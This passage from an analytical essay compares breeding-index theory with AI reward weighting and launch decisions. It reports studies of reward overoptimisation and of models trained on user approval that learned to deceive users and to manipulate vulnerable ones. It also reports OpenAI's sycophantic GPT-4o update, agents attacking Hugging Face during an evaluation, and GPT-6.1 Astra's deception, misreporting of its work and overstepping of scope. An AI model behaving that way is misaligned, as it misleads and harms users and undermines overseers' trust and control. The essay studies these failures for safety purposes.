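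It's still possible to calculate why it matters. Let $a$ be the share of a change that the next version inherits, and suppose each launch lowers honesty by $d$ through selection. After $n$ launches the total loss is

$$d\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{n-1}).$$

In the invented example, choosing the best of ten candidates by the optimal index lowers honesty by 0.23 standard deviations. If the same happened at each of five launches, the total decline would depend on $a$ as follows.

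| Share inherited | Loss of honesty after five launches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.17 |

If nothing carries over, each launch has its own small loss and the losses don't build up. If half carries over, the total loss never exceeds 0.47, however many launches follow. A gradual decline like that in dairy cattle requires the share carried over to be close to 1. Copying a model's weights probably gives a share near 1 at the start of the next round of training, but a new pretrained model with an old reward recipe could give much less. The results about a single launch, including the overestimate of the winner's honesty, hold for any value of $a$.

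The certainty of an estimate matters as well as its size. Van der Werf compares two bulls with the same estimated breeding value, one estimated with an accuracy of 0.95 and the other with 0.50. Their offspring have the same expected value, but the sons of the bull with the less accurate estimate vary more. He suggests that a breeder trying to produce one outstanding bull might prefer that bull, since she can discard the poor sons, while a commercial farmer might prefer the other. A developer is in the breeder's position when deciding which experimental version to train further, and in the farmer's when deciding what to ship. The same index score could reasonably lead to different choices in the two cases, but the index has no term for the certainty of the estimate.

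Developers also create variation on purpose. When two traits have a correlation of −0.5, a breeder has to search for the rare animal that is good at both, but a developer can try to make such a model by adding honesty training. This changes the average of all the candidates before selection, and may have a much larger effect than selection does. If new training raised honesty by 0.5 in every candidate, a loss of 0.23 from selection would still leave the shipped model's honesty 0.27 higher than the last one's.

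The covariances also depend on what staff deliberately varied among the candidates. If three candidates differ only in how strongly training rewarded user approval, appeal and honesty might move in opposite directions among them. If the three differ in how much factual data they saw, both might rise together. The formula for index weights still works when the developer knows the covariances for the current candidates, but last year's covariances predict this year's only if staff are still varying the same things. Comparing the chosen candidate directly with an older model, on fresh tests of each quality, doesn't require that assumption.

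## Training experiments: what changes when reward weights change

A developer can raise the honesty of every candidate by changing how it trains them, often by changing the weights on the reward signals. Launch weights only affect which trained candidate ships. If training has taught every candidate to flatter users, a developer that weights honesty heavily at launch will just pick the one that flatters least.

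The two kinds of weight work through similar arithmetic. Write the reward for a response as $r = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots$ In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, where $\eta$ measures how hard training pushes. The average of any trait $T$ in the model's responses then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[T]}{d\eta} = \mathrm{Cov}(r,T) = w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,T) + w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_2,T) + \dots$$

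The covariances are across the responses the model might give to the same prompt. This has the same form as the breeder's $\mathbf{b}'\mathbf{G}_j$, with responses in place of animals, so a trait with no training weight still changes if it is correlated with the weighted signals.

But the covariances describe the model at one point in training, and a single run can change the model enough to reverse a covariance's sign.

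### One reward, optimised too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a single reward. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked both that model's score and the gold reward.

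They did this by reinforcement learning and also by a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell while the small reward model's score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward fitted the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen responses have moved from what the original model would write. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with $n$ up to 60,000.

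Best-of-n sampling selects among a model's responses as a breeder selects among animals. For the best of 10, $d$ is 1.18 and the selection intensity is 1.54; for the best of 1,000, they are 2.43 and 3.24. Because $d$ is roughly proportional to the intensity, $\alpha d$ is the response to selection that a breeder would expect. Selection index theory has no counterpart to the term $-\beta d^2$.

Noise alone can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the small reward model's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward would be the score discounted by its reliability, just as a breeder discounts a cow's record. Gao and colleagues point out that the gold reward would then rise more slowly than the score but never fall. By the covariance formula, the gold reward peaks when its covariance with the score, among the responses the model now gives,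 reaches zero. A plausible reason is that the reward model is bad at judging the kinds of response that only heavy optimisation produces.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline and raised the gold reward, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't raise the gold reward at any given distance from that point, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings.

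Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for response length, a simple feature that smaller models tend to exaggerate, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Penalising one visible side effect therefore may not prevent a general loss of quality.

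Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also proved a ceiling on the gain:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and may do harm. More comparisons raise the ceiling slowly. Even if $p$ is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37 per cent.

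Over the range tested, the measured peaks grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.99. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the fact that growth is slow.

The proof also suggests that a reward model would be safer if it gave each response its expected gold reward, given the comparisons it was trained on. Under the proof's assumptions, the true average reward would then match the reward model's average however strongly training optimized for it, and the gain would level off instead of falling. Breeders do something similar when they move the estimates of poorly measured animals towards the average. A developer could check whether its reward model scores responses this way by asking people to rate the ones it scores highest.

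### Training on users' approval

Gao's experiment doesn't show which quality declined, because the gold reward is a single number. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave all the weight to user approval and then examined two unweighted qualities, honesty and the users' welfare.

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. In each round the model talked to these users, and training made its responses more like those that earned a thumbs-up and less like those that earned a thumbs-down. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, booking a trip, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

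Both neglected qualities declined within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the booking tool returned an error that users could not see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs or violence.

Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what they said about themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

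This is hard to predict from selection index theory, which treats each candidate as a whole. Suppose the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable rate harmful encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and the rest do the reverse.

| Model's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Gives everyone good advice | +0.96 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | +1.00 |

On average, harmful encouragement correlates strongly and negatively with approval, so a breeder choosing between the first two models would select against it. But training compares responses within each kind of conversation, and among vulnerable users the correlation is positive. Training therefore produces the third model, whose rating is only 0.04 higher than the second's. An A/B test could easily miss that difference.

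Standard tests also missed the harmful behaviour. Even when every simulated user rewarded it, training often had no effect on the model's scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. When 2 per cent of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. At that rate, a random sample of 100 users has a 13 per cent chance of including no vulnerable users, and a general benchmark may include nobody like them.

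Williams and colleagues changed the weights by mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was getting smaller.

Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling, which the filter did not catch. The most useful measure came from applying the same kind of judge to conversations from the settings the model had trained in. The judge could recognise the open harm in the therapy and political settings, but often missed the subtler manipulation in the other two.

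### Adding up helpfulness and safety

One remedy for a neglected quality is to give it a weight in the reward. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes training a therapy chatbot with a reward that weighted nine skills equally and subtracted a penalty for unsafe responses. With a penalty weight of zero, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. A weight of 0.1 kept violations low and preserved the gains in skill. At weights of 0.2 and 1.0, the total reward often became negative early in training, and training became unstable.

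The clinical scale behind those skills has eleven items. Two, guided discovery and the use of therapeutic techniques, got a weight of zero because raters did not agree well enough on how to score them. As with fertility in the early dairy indexes, any change in those two skills is a side effect of training on the other nine.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, tested a wider range of weights on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and set the reward to the helpfulness score minus $\nu$ times the harm score. They tried seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. At 0.5 and below, training improved helpfulness at the expense of safety, and at 5 and above it did the opposite. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance.

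Newer experiments find the same trade-off. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) varied the weight on helpfulness from zero to infinity and found that too high a weight undermined safety over long conversations. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused a request for sexual content, while one trained with a weight of 0.5 declined to write anything explicit but offered a romantic scene. Many people would prefer the second answer, so a lower safety weight doesn't always make the answer worse.

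The size of a reward weight means little unless the rewards are on a common scale. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on a film recommender, normalises each reward before adding them up and reports smooth trade-offs as the safety weight varies. But one of its configurations still uses a weight of 30 on relevance and 0.1 on safety, because the relevance reward is sparse and improves slowly. These weights don't imply that relevance is worth 300 times as much as safety, just as a breeder's index weights are not her economic weights.

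*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment on fixed weights. Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks where an agent uses simulated tools, such as deleting files to free disk space. Two other models judged each attempt, scoring its helpfulness and its safety from 0 to 3. He trained on helpfulness alone, safety alone, one after the other, and the average of the two, then tested on new tasks with the judge whose scores had not been used in training.

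In the training data, which came from 27 different models, safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated ($R^2$ = 0.01). Among the models Plaut trained, however, changes in safety and changes in helpfulness had a strong negative correlation (about −0.88, $R^2$ = 0.77). This example shows why correlations among existing models are a poor guide to the next set of candidates.

Training on the average of both scores produced another point on the same downward line, although the data included attempts that did well on both. An agent could do well on both by, for instance, looking up the missing information before acting. Plaut had far fewer usable examples for the combined score and doesn't know whether that, the training method or something more fundamental explains the result.

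If such models lie on a straight downward line when helpfulness is plotted against safety, any weighted sum of the two scores picks one end of the line, and a small change in the weights can switch the choice from the most helpful model to the safest. Better launch weights can't solve this problem, because they can only select among the models that training produced.

Plaut's experiment also bears on how much one version passes to the next. He measured how much of the safety gained in a first round of training survived a second round on helpfulness:

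$$\frac{\text{safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{safety}(H \text{ only})}{\text{safety}(S \text{ only}) - \text{safety}(H \text{ only})}$$

On average, 84 per cent of the safety survived later helpfulness training. When Plaut reversed the order, only 4 to 11 per cent of the helpfulness survived, so the share inherited can evidently differ a great deal between traits. Earlier work on chat models had found that later training, even on harmless data, could erode safety. Plaut attributes the difference between those findings and his own to the setting, but he hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was weak.

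### Constraints instead of weights

Dai and colleagues mainly proposed replacing the fixed weight with a limit on average cost. Training maximises helpfulness subject to that limit. The weight on cost, $\lambda$, is a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. A breeder's restricted index similarly fixes the response and derives the weight from it.

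Over three rounds, the share of responses that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. The model's rating from human raters rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness. The constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement, because each round also used new preference data, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

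Measuring the two qualities separately also mattered. Raters agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, but only 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference. Training on the overall preferences improved helpfulness but did much less for harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues found that the adaptive weight beat all seven fixed ones. This is slightly surprising, because a restricted index is an ordinary index with a different economic weight, so some fixed weight ought to do as well. They tested nothing between 2 and 5, so they may have missed that weight. Or the covariances may shift during training, so that no single weight is right throughout.

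The limit also applies only to an average. Dai and colleagues first wrote the condition for every response, but they could not guarantee that, so they limited the expected cost instead. If 95 responses cost −1 each and 5 cost +10, the average is −0.45, which is within a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method offers no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and extends the method to provide one. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also requires every version of the model that runs during training to meet the constraints. Both advances are mainly theoretical, and neither constrains harm that the cost model misses.

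*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which OpenAI sets a minimum safety standard for each response. A truly unsafe response earns zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one earns little. Under an equally weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, a fully helpful but unsafe response would earn as much as a perfectly safe refusal. With OpenAI's reward, the model can still score well on a risky request by offering safe help that stops short of what the user asked for.

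Some evidence suggests that focusing on the worst case changes results in ways that averages don't show. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* compared weighting every turn of a conversation equally with a rule based on the minimum safety score. Attacks succeeded 29 per cent of the time under equal weights and 10 per cent under the minimum rule, though the safety scores were almost the same (0.54 and 0.53). The paper's own method, which weights turns by how much their safety varies, achieved a better balance than either.

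Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to counter over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for how closely the wording matched a reference reply and another for whether the reply had the same intent. They defined true quality as the average of several other automatic measures that were not used as rewards. True quality rose and then fell as training increased either reward alone.

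The two rewards were correlated, and the best combination of levels differed from the two separate turning points. Moskovitz and colleagues set those levels as targets and trained the model to reach them while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2. This method is nearly the desired-gains index of Pesek and Baker. Moskovitz's method did better than a fixed weighting given the same number of trial runs, and held up better when training ran three times as long.

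Targets 10 per cent too high or too low gave worse results. The constraint protected the unweighted qualities only because the researchers had already measured them to set the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version of their method needs some access to the true measure. A developer with no measure of honesty could not set a target that protects it.

### What small models and simulated users can show

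Most of the models in these experiments have 1 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-2 has fewer. The experiments are good evidence about mechanisms because the covariance formula doesn't depend on model size, and the effects recur across sizes where researchers have checked. Gao and colleagues found that language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, although the larger one gained less from optimisation. Williams and colleagues produced harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

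These experiments are poor evidence about amounts, because a penalty of 0.1 or a target that can't be off by 10 per cent is specific to one model and one set of rewards. Frontier developers also combine more signals than these experiments do. A signal from users' thumbs-up ratings, such as the one OpenAI added to GPT-4o in April 2025, would be only one of them, and its influence would depend on its weight and on how strongly the others opposed it.

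The users were also simulated, with vulnerabilities written into their instructions, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward a model for encouraging them to do harm. It does show that a model will learn through training to identify such people if they exist and their messages contain recognisable signs. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting where users ask for advice is unrealistic. They also cite a study, published at about the same time, in which models learned to mislead real people judging their answers to factual and coding questions.

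The researchers could also check the gold reward at any point. A developer has only samples of human judgement, which are slow to collect and noisy, so it will find the peak late or not at all.

Trade-offs found in small models may also be too pessimistic. Plaut ran larger models on the same tasks without training them further. By one judge's scores, Llama 3.1 8B got 2.25 for helpfulness and 1.39 for safety, while GPT-5 got 2.49 and 2.62. OpenAI's training had evidently produced a model that was better on both, which none of Plaut's own training runs did. A developer that assumed his downward line always holds would accept an avoidable loss of safety.

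## Recorded launch decisions: what developers weighed and what they blocked

Companies rarely explain publicly how they decide whether to ship a trained model. OpenAI has given the fullest accounts. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and later that month gave up on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described some holds in less detail.

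### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put this update through its usual four checks. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

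No launch evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were working on related behaviour such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. In a breeder's terms, sycophancy was a trait in the objective, but nobody recorded it, so it couldn't enter the index.

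OpenAI launched the model because users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

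The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because users would probably like a better model and might also like a more flattering one. In the invented example where appeal and honesty correlate at −0.5, each extra point on the appeal score lowers the best estimate of honesty by a third of a point. If a similar relationship held here, a strong A/B result was a reason to check more carefully for flattery.

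*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who likes an answer today may trust the model less after a month of such answers. OpenAI said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible but hard to do, since short-term metrics only weakly predicted long-term effects in Tripuraneni and colleagues' data.

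A developer can treat even a vague complaint from testers as a noisy score. Suppose that 5 per cent of candidates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty ones and 15 per cent of the rest. A complaint then raises the chance of a fault from 5 per cent to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.1425), or 17 per cent. The developer should hold the update if the harm from shipping a faulty model is more than about five times the benefit of shipping a sound one. That condition is probably easy to meet for an update mostly about personality. The 60 and 15 per cent are invented, but a company that recorded its testers' comments before each launch could estimate the real figures.

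Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks the decision reflects how AI researchers are trained. They improve models by raising scores, and with hundreds of scores to review before a release, they can easily assume the scores cover everything. He reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field believed OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose, but he blames errors in training and evaluation.

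Lambert also asks whether the withdrawn model might have been a better assistant for most purposes, failing only when people wanted to reflect on their lives or argue something through. If so, an average over all users would have hidden the problem, as it did in the experiment where 2 per cent of simulated users were vulnerable. OpenAI's account partly supports this. The company wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The economic weight on resisting flattery had therefore risen while the launch process stayed the same.

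### Changes that pass separately and fail together

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

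Under the covariance formula for training, this can happen without any unusual interaction between the changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal has a covariance of −0.5 with sycophancy and two new signals each have a covariance of +0.3, all with a weight of 1.

| Reward signals in use | Rate of change in sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Primary signal | −0.5 |
| Primary signal and first new signal | −0.2 |
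| Primary signal and second new signal | −0.2 |
| All three | +0.1 |

Training with either new signal alone still makes the model less sycophantic. A developer that checked only the direction of change would approve both signals, and training with both would then make the model more sycophantic.

Losses can also build up unnoticed at the launch stage. Suppose three changes each raise appeal by 0.5 and lower honesty by 0.4, the developer values the two equally, and honesty below −1 causes harm worth 5. Each change alone is worth +0.1, but together they bring honesty to −1.2, for a total of 1.5 − 1.2 − 5 = −4.7. Even with an honesty test of reliability 0.8, the error in comparing two models is about 0.7, so the developer would probably miss each loss of 0.4.

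Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings, and suggests that the problem arose because this model was too easy to over-optimise. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards will always improve the simplest one. He also quotes the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. A thumbs-up button collects that kind of judgement. These explanations are informed guesses, because OpenAI didn't publish the weights on its signals.

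Testing every combination of changes is impractical, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. A developer can test the final combination, and OpenAI did, but none of those tests covered the quality that had declined.

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to block on the strength of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. Four such standards could stop many good models. If each wrongly rejected 10 per cent of good candidates, and the errors were independent, together they would reject 34 per cent. OpenAI did not say how strict the standards would be.

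### GPT-6 Astra: a restricted release

OpenAI also has a policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, which rates how dangerous a model's abilities could be. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a rating of Critical in cybersecurity for Astra, which was then unreleased. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
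- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), further testing confirmed the rating. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Staff worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so they built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also directed Astra against a hardened browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

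In a weighted sum, a higher score on a useful skill can only help a candidate. Under OpenAI's framework, Astra's score also raised the standard its safeguards had to meet before release. The safeguards had to stop criminals from using the model for serious attacks and stop the model from making such attacks on its own.

On a set of prompts designed to get around the rules on cyber help, Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent, so the share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. Other things equal, Astra would cause less harm through misuse than Sol as long as each successful request did less than 4.8 times as much damage. *Path to Astra* does not estimate that ratio. An attacker can also try again, and if attempts were independent, ten attempts on Astra would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. That is a good reason to have further layers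 of protection, as OpenAI does.

The second danger had become real in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that evaluation into honeypots, tests that tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch statement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 per cent for Sol on a similarly described test, so the figure probably depends on the set-up or on what counts as an attempt. Astra may still attempt such attacks occasionally, since even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

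OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and began the release on 3 September. It based this judgement on several kinds of evidence and published no formula for it. At first, only a small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions, and defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. USDA publishes separate indexes for farms with different needs, but every farmer can buy the same bulls. An AI developer, by contrast, can give each group of users different access to one model, so it doesn't have to judge the whole release by its most dangerous user.

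According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said the restrictions would prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their defences. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. False alarms are hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Suppose 1 task in 10,000 is misuse, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Only about 1 flag in 100 would point to actual misuse.

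OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. As with Gibson and Kennedy's implied weights, accepting a known loss to meet a standard shows that a company values the standard at least that much.

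### GPT-6.1 Astra: a blocked release

OpenAI planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. The model also reportedly tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

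Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was less likely to stop before finishing complex work, a problem OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

This looks like a correlated response. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks, it may strengthen a general tendency to keep going, even when the model should stop and ask. Milk yield and fertility were linked in a similar way, through the energy a cow draws from her body. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression, so this explanation is only plausible.

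Jain described safety decisions as involving "a trade-off", but also said that the model had not quite met the bar. A developer can use both rules by weighing costs and benefits when it sets the bar, then applying the bar to each candidate without weighing them again. The main advantage is that staff settle the trade-off before they have an attractive candidate.

In April 2025 OpenAI went with good scores despite vague doubts. In September 2026 it scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The original report didn't name the evaluations. The decision is consistent with the part of OpenAI's 2025 promise that concerned deception, a trait it had earlier measured mainly to track progress. It doesn't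 test the harder part of the promise, which was to block a launch on testers' impressions even when the scores are good.

OpenAI also lost fairly little by blocking the release. GPT-6 Astra had come out only 25 days earlier and stayed in service. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so even if GPT-6.1 had come out on 1 October, it would have been the newest version for only 47 days. By blocking it, OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1's advantage over GPT-6 for that period, plus any customers who left for a competitor. This assumes that GPT-6.2 would have come out at the same time anyway. A developer loses less by enforcing minimum standards when it already has a good model in service and can produce a new candidate quickly.

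InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It is also OpenAI's first public release rated High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The company responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. It also rated the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which it sells for everyday work, Critical in cybersecurity. That rating had applied to one flagship model in September and was extended to OpenAI's general-purpose assistant within eleven weeks, so safeguards for Critical models now affect many more ordinary users.

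Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their access to the internet. An outsider would need results for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests to know whether OpenAI had solved the problem with scope. Comparing GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6.1 could show an improvement even if GPT-6.2 were worse than GPT-6, the model it replaced.

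### Holds at Anthropic and Meta

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get dangerous help, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also restricted internal use of one frontier model, he wrote, while staff continued testing it and strengthened their monitoring. Johnson (2026) quotes the main passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

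Because the classifiers are separate from the model, Anthropic could in principle ship the same model once the classifiers improved, whereas OpenAI had to change how GPT-6.1 itself behaved. A developer that puts the model's scores and the safeguards' scores into one weighted sum would lose this distinction, which determines how long a delay is likely to last.

Some coverage confused the hold with a separate delay in training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes them. Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which Amodei described as a precaution, not a response to any particular security or safety risk. The company kept releasing other models during the autumn.

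Earlier in the year, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to an October statement by Amodei cited in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. If this is accurate, the delay was longer than the one caused by OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1, and probably did more damage to the company's competitive position.

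Meta also delayed a release, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This identifies the kind of trait that held the model back, but not the test or standard it failed.

### Thresholds compared with weights

Unlike a breeder's minimum standards, the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework apply to dangerous abilities. A model that reaches a threshold may still ship if its safeguards are strong enough, so higher capability raises the minimum standard for safeguards.

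There is a good reason for this structure. If $c$ is the damage a model could do through misuse and $s$ is the share of misuse that safeguards stop, the expected harm is proportional to

$$c\,(1 - s).$$

The value of an increase in $s$ is then proportional to $c$, so the same improvement in safeguards is worth twice as much for a model that could do twice the damage. A linear index can't represent this because it has one fixed weight on safeguards. The invented candidates below illustrate the difference.

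| Candidate | Capability | Safeguards | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Q | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| R | 2.5 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

The simple sum picks Q, which has the greatest capability but weak safeguards. Suppose instead that the developer requires safeguards of at least 1.0 for models with capability below 2 and at least 2.5 for the rest. Q fails, and the developer selects R. If R didn't exist, the developer could still ship P. A single floor of 2.5 for every model would also have rejected P, although P is too weak to do much harm.

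A stepped rule is weak near its threshold, where a noisy capability test can put a model on the wrong side. A model with a capability of 1.9 needs safeguards of only 1.0, while one at 2.1 needs 2.5. OpenAI reduced this risk with Astra by imposing stricter controls when it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting to confirm that the model had reached it. If the error on a capability score has a standard deviation of 0.5, a developer that wanted a 95 per cent chance of catching a model whose true capability is exactly 2 would need to apply the stricter rule to anything scoring above about 1.2.

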